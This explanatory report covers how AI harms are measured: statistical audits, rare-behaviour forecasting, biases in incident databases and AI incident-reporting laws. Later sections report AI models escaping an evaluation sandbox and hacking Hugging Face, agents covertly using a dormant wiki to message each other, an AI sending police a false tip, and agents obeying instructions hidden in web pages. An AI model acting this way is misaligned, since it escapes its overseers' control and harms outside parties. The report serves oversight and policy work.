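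The same problem arises when regulators look for bias in a decision system, such as one that advises on benefits or hiring. Suppose the system makes mistakes in 1% of cases for one group and 2% for another. The second group faces twice the risk, but both rates are low, so it takes many cases to tell them apart. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

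Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The first number is 1.96 instead of 1.645 because the test covers differences in either direction. With rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 cases in each group.

A large group will reach 2,300 cases quickly, but a small one may take years. If a system decides 1,000 cases a month and 5% of them concern members of a minority, that group will take almost four years to reach 2,300. Even if evaluators knew the majority's error rate exactly, they would still need about 1,500 cases from the minority, which would take two and a half years. Throughout that time, members of the minority would face twice the risk of a mistake, and no one could reliably show it.

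Checking many groups makes this harder. An auditor who compares 20 groups with the rest at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if the system treats everyone equally. The usual correction is to require stronger evidence for each comparison, which raises the number of cases needed per group from 2,300 to about 4,400. Subgroups such as older women with a disability are smaller still.

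These calculations also assume that someone knows which decisions were mistakes. An employer rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. In Utah's pilot a physician judges each early renewal, which largely solves that problem, but there may still be too few cases to prove much about small groups of patients. If 5% of the first 1,250 patients had kidney disease, there would be about 62 of them. Even with no mistakes among those 62, the error rate for such patients could still be almost 5%.

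An auditor can reduce the delay by checking a larger share of cases from small groups than from large ones. This works when the small groups have enough unchecked cases, so it won't help with a group that has hardly used the system.

### Harms that nobody has recorded yet

The methods above apply to harms that someone has decided to count, and they require data on how often people used the system. Incident databases usually lack this usage data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tried to account for usage of self-driving cars by dividing incidents by the miles driven in California. The number of incidents rose very slightly over time while the rate per mile fell, as would happen if people were simply using the cars more. However, neither trend was statistically significant, and some of the incidents happened outside California. The example shows why a rising count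 need not mean rising danger, but it does not establish whether the cars became safer.

One useful estimate requires only the list of incidents, sorted by type. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed it during their wartime codebreaking. It gives the chance that the next incident will be of a type not yet on the list:

chance of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / total number of incidents

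This works because an incident that is the only one of its type would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The share of such incidents in the list is a good guide to how likely the next incident is to be of a new type.

Suppose a database holds 1,000 incidents, and 40 types appear in it exactly once. The estimated chance that the next incident will be a new type is 40/1,000, or 4%, with a margin of error of one or two percentage points. A regulator could expect roughly one new type in the next 25 incidents. If only 5 types had appeared once, the estimate would be 0.5%, and concentrating on known harms would be more reasonable.

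The estimate does not show what the new harm will be or how much damage it will do. A new type of harm is not necessarily an unforeseen risk, since experts may have predicted it long before it first occurred. The estimate also depends on how finely one sorts the incidents. Someone who counts "wrong drug" and "wrong dose" as separate types will find more types that appear only once than someone who counts both as "prescription errors".

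Biased reporting can raise or lower the estimate. Journalists may cover the first case of a strange new harm but ignore the fiftieth case of a familiar one. If all 40 one-off incidents in the example were reported but only half of the other 960 were, the database would hold 520 incidents and the estimate would be nearly 8%. People may also not realise that an AI system caused an unfamiliar harm. If half of the one-off incidents went unreported as a result, the estimate would fall to about 2%. A harm that nobody links to AI will not affect the estimate, however common it is.

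### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

AI developers face the same problem of scale as carmakers. If a developer runs a million test conversations and a model never gives instructions for making a dangerous chemical, the rule of three puts the rate at no more than 3 in a million. At that rate, the model could still give such instructions 3,000 times over a billion real conversations.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to get more information from each test than the rule of three, which uses only whether the test ended in failure. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a safe answer most of the time and a harmful one occasionally. The method uses the probability that a query produces the harmful behaviour, called its elicitation probability. Queries with probabilities of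 one in a million and one in a trillion will both almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but the first is more worrying.

The highest elicitation probability that researchers find tends to rise as they try more queries, and Jones and colleagues found that it rises predictably. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of one in ten million, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in a million. If the pattern continued, the probability for the worst of a million queries would be about one in a thousand. These numbers are invented, and the real relationship may not be this simple. Engineers use similar reasoning when they estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

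The forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as the researchers had tested, and for behaviours as different as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power. This is much better than waiting for a failure. But a test of 1,000 queries would still support forecasts only up to a million, and popular models receive far more than that. A developer would have to test about a million queries to forecast what will happen over a billion.

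The test queries also have to resemble the ones people will send. The deployment simulations that Williams and colleagues ran for OpenAI could help because they use real conversations, though with an older model. Malicious users are a harder problem because they search for the worst query. A developer can also measure the elicitation probability only of behaviours it has already thought of, so these forecasts turn some uncertainties into measurable risks but do not cover unforeseen risks.

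### When the past record stops applying

All of these methods assume that future cases will resemble past ones, which is often false for AI systems. Even when the assumption holds, a clean record supports only modest predictions. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study software reliability, argued in 1993 that if a program has run for a certain time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing.

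Developers keep changing the software, so Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many versions. Waymo says it combines the miles because studies of other car safety features do the same, recent miles make up most of the total, and dividing the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. These are good reasons when judging whether the service as a whole has prevented injuries. But the combined record doesn't establish that this month's version is safe. For that, Waymo relies on its own tests and review before release.

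An update that fixes one problem can cause another. In 2023, a car from Waymo's former competitor Cruise dragged a woman about 20 feet because it tried to pull over after hitting her. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have responded by making its cars less likely to move after a crash. In November 2025, a teenager in Arizona got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Whether or not the two events are connected, a rule against moving after a crash would have helped the woman but is wrong for a case like the teenager's.

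Changes in use can matter as much as changes in software. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little, and none of the cities in it gets much snow. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 near San Francisco, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison would not include this crash, both because it happened on a freeway and because nothing touched the Waymo. A record from city streets is weak evidence of how often such crashes would happen if the cars used freeways every day.

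Finally, cases may not be independent. A developer might test a model on 1,000 prompts made from 100 scenarios, each worded in ten ways. If the wording rarely affects the result, the developer learns little more than 100 separate tests would have shown, and a run with no failures puts the failure rate below about 3%, not 0.3%.

Shared software also allows one fault to affect a whole fleet at once, whereas other drivers stay awake when one human driver falls asleep. In April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese service Apollo Go suddenly stopped across the city of Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. The service had reported more than 118 million driverless miles two months earlier, but those miles were not separate tests of what would happen if all the cars stopped together.

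## How a harm becomes an incident record

Researchers could check Waymo's safety because the company must report its crashes and chooses to publish its mileage. Few other AI systems have a record like that. Most of what the public knows about AI harms comes from databases of news stories, such as the AI Incident Database (AIID), and many harms are never recorded in them.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a database as a funnel. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it and make a record. The record must then reach a person willing to report it, a database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. One of the paper's invented examples is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where most people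 don't speak English. A bank using the model could turn down a woman because of her address, even though she would have repaid the loan.

### From a refused loan to a database entry

A woman who is refused a loan can't tell that the bank treated her unfairly unless she compares her application with those of similar people in other postcodes, and only the bank has those applications. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car needs no such comparison to recognize the harm, so biased refusals are much more likely than crashes to go unnoticed.

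If she does suspect unfairness, she may blame a bank clerk, because the refusal letter doesn't mention a model. Other harms reach the databases with part of the cause missing. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that more than a third of the incidents recorded since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer. When a scam circulates on Facebook, journalists name Meta but usually can't say which tool the scammers used.

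Next, somebody has to record the harm and make it public. The bank has the best evidence and little reason to release it. The woman could sue, but one refused loan may not be worth a lawyer's fee, and it makes a dull news story. Even dramatic harms can take years to be recorded. Police in Maryland arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, allegedly relying on a lead from facial recognition software. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists her arrest among the records AIID added between May and July 2026.

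Even if a local newspaper prints the woman's story, somebody still has to submit it to AIID. Mengesha and colleagues report that AIID had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these people pass on stories they happen to read, and nearly all the stories are in English.

One editor's search can therefore affect which harms are recorded. Atherton, who edits AIID, noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo and searched back through the local press. As a result, 14 of the 25 records of political manipulation that AIID added in those three months concern Kosovo. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a place. A country may appear to have few incidents only because no editor has made a similar search there.

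Finally, an editor or a program has to decide what kind of harm it was and how serious. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* describes a trial in which two experts independently rated ten AIID incidents. Their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the experts' eventual consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but the experts had not agreed much. A chart of "severe" incidents would therefore partly reflect who did the rating.

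The losses compound at each step. If a kind of harm has an 80% chance of getting through each of the six steps in the funnel, about 26% of cases (0.8⁶) will end up in the database. If the chance is 50%, only 1.6% (0.5⁶) will. So a modest disadvantage at every step makes one kind of harm about 17 times rarer in the database than another that happens equally often.

Mengesha and colleagues think a harm is most likely to become an incident record if it is sudden, dramatic, new and obviously caused by AI, and if the victim speaks English and has money and a public voice. They think slow, widely spread harms to poor or remote people are the least likely to be recorded. In their credit example, the bank eventually replaces the model and nobody ever identifies the pattern. These rankings are informed judgements, since no one has a full list of harms to compare the databases with.

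### Three public databases

Sean McGregor recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that he began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2018. Its human editors review each submission and group reports of the same event into one entry. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which is almost entirely automated.

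The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how news articles become incident records. A news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events, of which about 1,000 concern AI. A language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem to involve no harm or danger, and a larger model, GPT-4o, checks the rest. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. A third model writes a summary and looks for duplicates among the ten most similar entries in the database.

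The AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works more like AIID. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), it too draws mainly on general and trade news, and its editors review public submissions.

| | AIID | OECD AIM | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Submitted reports, mostly news | Automatic feed of world news | Submitted reports, mostly news |
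| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Incidents (actual harm) and hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) | Incidents and controversies, including ones about simpler algorithms and automation |
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models | Human editors |
| Size | Numbering past 1,780 in late 2026 | About 19,050 entries in mid-November 2026 | Hundreds of incidents in 2025 |

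The AI Incident Database (AIID) gives incidents ID numbers that are slightly higher than its count of incidents. The latest figure comes from an entry about a boy's death in Lebanon on the database's *Large language model developers* page. After AIID's editors accept a record, MIT's tracker uses language models to sort it by type and severity.

OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) is more than ten times the size of AIID, partly because it also includes hazards, which made up 5,312 of its 14,530 entries when Mengesha and colleagues checked in 2026. Some of its labels are also doubtful. In November 2026, it listed a 12-hour Microsoft outage as an AI incident, although Microsoft denied that AI had caused it. It listed a start-up's failure to pay its staff as a hazard because the company builds military robots. In Greece, a woman recognised a scam that used an imitation of her daughter's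 voice, and she locked the fraudster in a room. AIM lists this as an incident, though it was closer to a near miss by the definitions used here.

Duplicates inflate the total further. AIM adds new articles to an event for four days, and later ones may become separate entries. Lawsuits and anniversaries can prompt new articles months afterwards. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases of chatbots and self-harm and found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

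AIID's editors catch more duplicates, but a single entry can still cover one person or thousands. The same search of AIID returned 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. An AI model estimated that those records covered 2 cases of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two 2025 entries that described large groups of users or chatbots.

### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

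Even perfect editing would leave a larger problem. The number of records depends on how much people use AI, how often it harms them, and how many of the harms somebody records:

records = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

The databases supply only the number on the left. The following figures, which are invented, show how far it can mislead.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
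| Uses | 10 million | 30 million | 40 million |
| Harms per million uses | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Total harms | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| Share recorded | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Records | 20 | 60 | 24 |

In the second year, the number of recorded incidents triples even though the rate of harm per use halves. In the third, journalists lose interest and the number of recorded incidents falls by more than half, although both the rate and the total number of harms rise. A regulator who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that the third year was safer than the second.

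The same doubt applies to the real counts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. During 2025, the number of people using ChatGPT each week rose from 300 million to about 850 million. ChatGPT use is a poor denominator for car crashes or deepfakes, but it shows that use of one product can grow much faster than the incident count. Past totals also change as editors add older cases, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

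In a conference talk, OECD (2026) reported that incidents were rising in number but stable as a share of all AI-related events in the news. By November 2026, the share had fallen, according to AIM's own page. Using the share adjusts for the growth of AI coverage, but it doesn't measure risk. The share would fall if newspapers printed more stories about AI companies' stock prices, even though no one would be safer.

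Media attention also shifts between kinds of harm. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes and finds that some have gained a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and others have declined. Booth notes that reports of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of people using AI maliciously had grown eightfold since 2022. There may have been fewer biased decisions in 2025, or news coverage may have shifted to deepfakes. Because discrimination so rarely becomes an incident record, a fall in the count is very weak evidence of improvement.

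### Estimating the denominator

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate the quantities that a raw count combines. An analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best source available, and abstains if experts can't agree to within a factor of 100.

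The trends in exposure and in harm per exposure together give a problem one of four labels. It is "escalating" if both are growing and "receding" if neither is. It is "mitigating" if more people are exposed but each exposure does less harm, and "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but each exposure does more. The labels show only the direction of each trend, so a "mitigating" problem can still hurt more people every year.

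In its main example, the paper estimates how many times chatbots encouraged Americans who talked to them about suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The paper applied that share to the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot, which gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. OpenAI's figures also suggested that ChatGPT's default model responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, then 20% and later 8% as new models came out. By these estimates, bad responses rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while their share of conversations fell from 60% to 33%.

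Mengesha and colleagues label this "mitigating" with medium confidence. Allowing for rough margins of error, they estimate a 59% chance that this label is right and a 10% chance that "escalating" is right, with the rest too close to call.

The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation is OpenAI's finding about its own models, extended to every other company's. The estimate of harm multiplies the number of conversations by OpenAI's rate of bad responses, so dividing it by the number of conversations gives that rate back. OpenAI also measured the rate on conversations it described as challenging, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The incident databases contributed only a minimum, far below the estimate.

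The method at least makes such dependence easy to see, and it allows analysts to conclude that they don't know. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. They also acknowledge that their method will not discover new ways AI causes harm, since an analyst has to name a harm before estimating it.

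### Who answers for a harm

Richards and colleagues used AIID to study what happens after a harm becomes public. They analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025. Since 2023 its editors had been marking reports that contained a response, meaning an official public statement from the system's developer or deployer. Only 48 incidents had a response.

Even that number is too high, because only 5 of the 163 reports marked as responses met the definition. Among them were Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch, and an incident report from a company whose security robot had run into a toddler. The companies promised to learn from what had happened but didn't say what they had learned or would change.

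The other 158 reports contained reactions from victims, parents and politicians, or comments that journalists and regulators had requested. Companies often used these comments to blame someone else. When a hospital found that a program for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it.

Richards and colleagues found that incidents were less likely to get a response when it was clear whom to ask for one. Incidents in which the same organisation had developed and deployed the system made up about 45% of the total, but only 33% of those with responses. Incidents in which nobody knew the developer or the deployer made up 9.4% of the total, but 29% of those with responses. Most of these involved deepfakes. Richards and colleagues suggest that when victims have nobody to hold responsible, other people mobilise on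 their behalf.

That explanation is plausible, but 29% of 48 is only 14 incidents. Timing may also account for some of the difference. Editors started marking responses in 2023, just as deepfakes were becoming the most common subject of new records, so older kinds of incident had less chance of being marked. And because the maker of an anonymous deepfake is unknown, the "responses" to it come from other people, and show that the public was angry rather than that anyone answered for the harm.

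Richards and colleagues also offer tentative evidence that companies take harm to organisations more seriously than harm to individuals. Microsoft wrote a blog post when Tay offended its users, but when another of its systems harmed an organisation, it opened an official investigation within a month. More worryingly, many of the records in which a public body used another developer's system concern the police, and some describe wrongful arrests. Richards and colleagues found only one response among them, about changes to Detroit's use of facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

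### The comparison with aviation

McGregor modelled AIID on aviation, where investigators publish detailed accounts of accidents so that the whole industry can avoid repeating them. Richards and colleagues conclude that AIID has failed at this. News stories seldom explain why a system went wrong, and no developer or deployer appears to have submitted a response directly. They mention one study that did extract detailed lessons, identifying 24 sources of risk from the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Its author could do so because transport regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings, which almost never happens with other AI incidents.

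McGregor concedes much of this. He had hoped that companies and governments would share their incident data, but eight years later they mostly do not. He thinks companies hold back for fear of being sued, because a plaintiff's lawyer would look for a candid account of a failure. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Governments already share information about security flaws, but data that could increase the liability of powerful companies is politically harder to collect. The EU and California require reports only of the most serious cases.

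Richards and colleagues reply that the database is valuable as a record of how society reacts to harm. Their best example is a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where students circulated fake nude images of their classmates. The 21 responses in the database trace the case from the parents' first letter through the school and the police to legislators who called for new laws.

This works well for Westfield because so many journalists covered it. It is much less reliable where the database records no response. If a wrongful arrest has no response on record, the police may have said nothing, no reporter may have followed up, or no editor may have marked the story. The bias that makes AIID a poor guide to how often harms occur also affects its record of responses.

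The aviation comparison may also set the standard too high, because engineers can learn from an incident without a full investigation. In April 2026, a Waymo reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a waterway. The news story may not explain what the car's software got wrong, but it gives every robotaxi company enough reason to test its cars on flooded roads. For unforeseen risks, the databases are most useful for adding to the list of known harms, which takes only one reliable record, however often the harm occurs.

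Knowing why the car failed would be even more useful, but usually only the company knows. McGregor now advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the risk of lawsuits. This could make each company's products safer, but a competitor whose product has the same fault might not learn of it until its customers were hurt.

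## Legal duties to report AI incidents

A company that knows why its AI system failed rarely gains anything by telling others. Several governments now require companies to report such failures, but their laws cover different companies and events. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI notified European regulators, but officials in California, where it has its headquarters, said the event fell below the threshold for a report.

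### The parts of a reporting duty

A reporting law has to specify who must report, which events count, how soon the report is due, who investigates, and who sees the result. In 2021, for example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road regulator, issued a standing order on driverless cars that requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. When a Cruise car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in October 2023, the company had one day to file its first report. Cruise filed on time but left out the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

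That crash happened in public, so NHTSA did not have to rely on Cruise's account alone. When a model misbehaves on its developer's computers, the developer may have the only record. A reporting duty for AI developers therefore depends heavily on how well they monitor their systems. Most deadlines start when the company discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can take months to notice a problem and still report it on time.

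Lawmakers also have to decide whether an event must cause harm before companies have to report it. Requiring actual harm keeps the number of reports small and gives companies a fairly clear test, but it leaves out near misses, even those that almost led to disaster.

### Five duties compared

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that score credit or screen job applicants. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines under Article 55 for the developers who sign it. The table compares these duties with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the June 2025 version of NHTSA's standing order.

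| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 and code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | US standing order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers of such models | Named makers and operators of automated vehicles |
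| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | The same outcomes, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from loss of control or a compromised model; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Close to California's | Crashes involving, for example, death, hospital treatment or an airbag; lesser crashes with over $1,000 of damage |
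| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for lesser ones |
| Who investigates | The provider, under a national regulator | The provider, under the EU's AI Office | The state reviews reports but need not investigate | A new office in the state's financial regulator oversees developers | NHTSA can open its own investigation |
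| Who sees the result | Regulators | Regulators | State officials; the legislature gets an anonymised yearly summary | State officials, with a yearly report | The public, with some details removed |
| Position in December 2026 | Little practical effect, because the EU has delayed its main high-risk rules | In force since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force |

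Only the EU's duties extend to discrimination. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), includes "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Once the high-risk rules apply, a credit model that penalises people from certain postcodes could therefore lead to a report under Article 73 if someone notices the pattern.

California's threshold is much higher. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. The third kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term the law reserves for single events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no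 harm, but the model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

California lawmakers narrowed their bill before it passed. An earlier version required companies to report the theft of a model's code even if nobody was physically hurt, according to the San Francisco Public Press. New York's legislature passed a broader bill in 2025, which would have required companies to report events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesperson for the bill's sponsor told the San Francisco Public Press that this phrase could cover events that had not yet hurt anyone. Before signing the bill, the governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, though New York kept its much shorter reporting deadline.

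Penalties also differ between California and the EU. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, as WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) explains. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

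A separate federal rule would require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, whether a person or an AI system carried them out. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still awaiting White House review in November.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models left their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. More than one model took part, and KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a report that there were three. OpenAI itself disclosed the breach.

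*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold. The definitions in SB 53 explain why. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but nobody died or suffered a bodily injury. An unsupervised cyberattack is among the kinds of conduct the law associates with catastrophe, but this one caused far less harm than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Only the deception category is arguable. The exception for tests might not apply, because a test of hacking ability is not obviously "designed to elicit" deception of the developer. But the models would also have had to deceive OpenAI, and breaking out of a test environment does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone.

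Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says the governor should have accepted his earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. The argument that the Hugging Face breach was reportable would have been much stronger under that wording, or under the bill that New York's legislature passed.

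OpenAI notified the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. One difficulty is that Article 55 applies to models that a company has placed on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was a research model it had never released (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). A developer whose unreleased model caused similar damage might argue that it had no duty to report.

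Anthropic, Google and Meta, like OpenAI, said that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations that summer (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Many of the companies' researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes, which would mean the public knows about only a tiny fraction of them.

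### What OpenAI asked California to change

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026, about a month after the breach, it became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defined these as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and compromise confidential information held there. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

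The new definition matters more than the extension to models under development. SB 53 already requires a report to state whether an incident involved internal use of a model, so the law does not exempt a model merely because the public cannot use it. Without a lower threshold for harm, the Hugging Face breach would probably still not have been reportable. OpenAI's definition covers conduct that "could" compromise a third party, so it would include some near misses, but not most misbehaviour unrelated to hacking.

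OpenAI may have had several motives for its proposal. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors. The proposal also let OpenAI show regulators and investors that it took safety seriously. Neither motive makes the proposal bad, but a company that has just had an embarrassing incident has an interest in how the law defines future incidents.

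The request came ten days before the legislature's last day to pass bills, which left little time to amend the law. The governor's deadline to sign that session's bills was 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). In November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure. The state can revisit the question each year, because the law directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend annual updates, according to Governor Newsom's office (2025).

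### Late discovery

The Hugging Face breach came to light within weeks, but other incidents took longer. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters established that OpenAI's leadership had by then known for weeks.

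OpenAI has since filed a report with the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report. The date matters because Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay". According to The Next Web, the code of practice has no obvious deadline for such a case, because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable damage. OpenAI's proposed change to SB 53 would probably not have covered the incident either, unless the agents had compromised confidential information.

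Anthropic also took until late September 2026 to detect a false tip that its AI had sent to the police in July, and it told the police in October. Even if a 15-day deadline had applied, it would have started only when the company detected the tip. Anthropic might therefore have met the deadline even though the police had held false information for more than two months.

A shorter deadline would not solve this problem, since New York's 72-hour deadline also starts only when the developer learns of the incident. Requiring developers to monitor for incidents would help, as would giving outsiders a way to report what they find. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, but does not require the office to review them, as it does for developers' reports. The police also could not have reported the tip without knowing that it came from an AI system.

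### The federal definitions

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for companies that train and test AI agents. It uses the government's new term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI). The guidance defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits or safeguards their operator has set, even if no one outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

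Under these definitions, the Hugging Face breach was a control incident, and the wiki takeover almost certainly was too. The false police tip would qualify if nobody had instructed the AI to send it, because the guidance lists unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example. A California-style definition depends on how badly people were hurt, whereas the federal one depends on whether the agent stayed within its limits. A control incident can therefore be harmless, and would then be at most a near miss as the term is used here.

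The federal definition also leaves out some serious harms. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agent is considered to have acted on instructions under the guidance, so the hidden instructions do not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The definition also excludes a credit model that treats applicants unfairly while working exactly as its operator intended.

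The guidance recommends that companies coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, share information publicly and set up channels for outsiders to report incidents to the company. Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy agents, not only those that train them. All of this is voluntary. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

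California could make some federal guidance binding. A clause of SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws or guidance whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard, and breaking it would violate California law. This would spare companies duplicate reports, but would not by itself lower California's reporting threshold for developers that kept following the state's rules.

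### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation, published a set of proposals in September 2026 in response to these incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of recent cases from outside researchers, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents had breached and the developers' own announcements. It makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

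1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to identify which agent did something.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Test "safe harbour" arrangements, which give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports.
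7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

These proposals address most of the gaps in the existing laws. They would bring more events to regulators' attention and preserve records for investigators. Without those records, an investigator who arrives three months after an agent misbehaved may have only the developer's summary.

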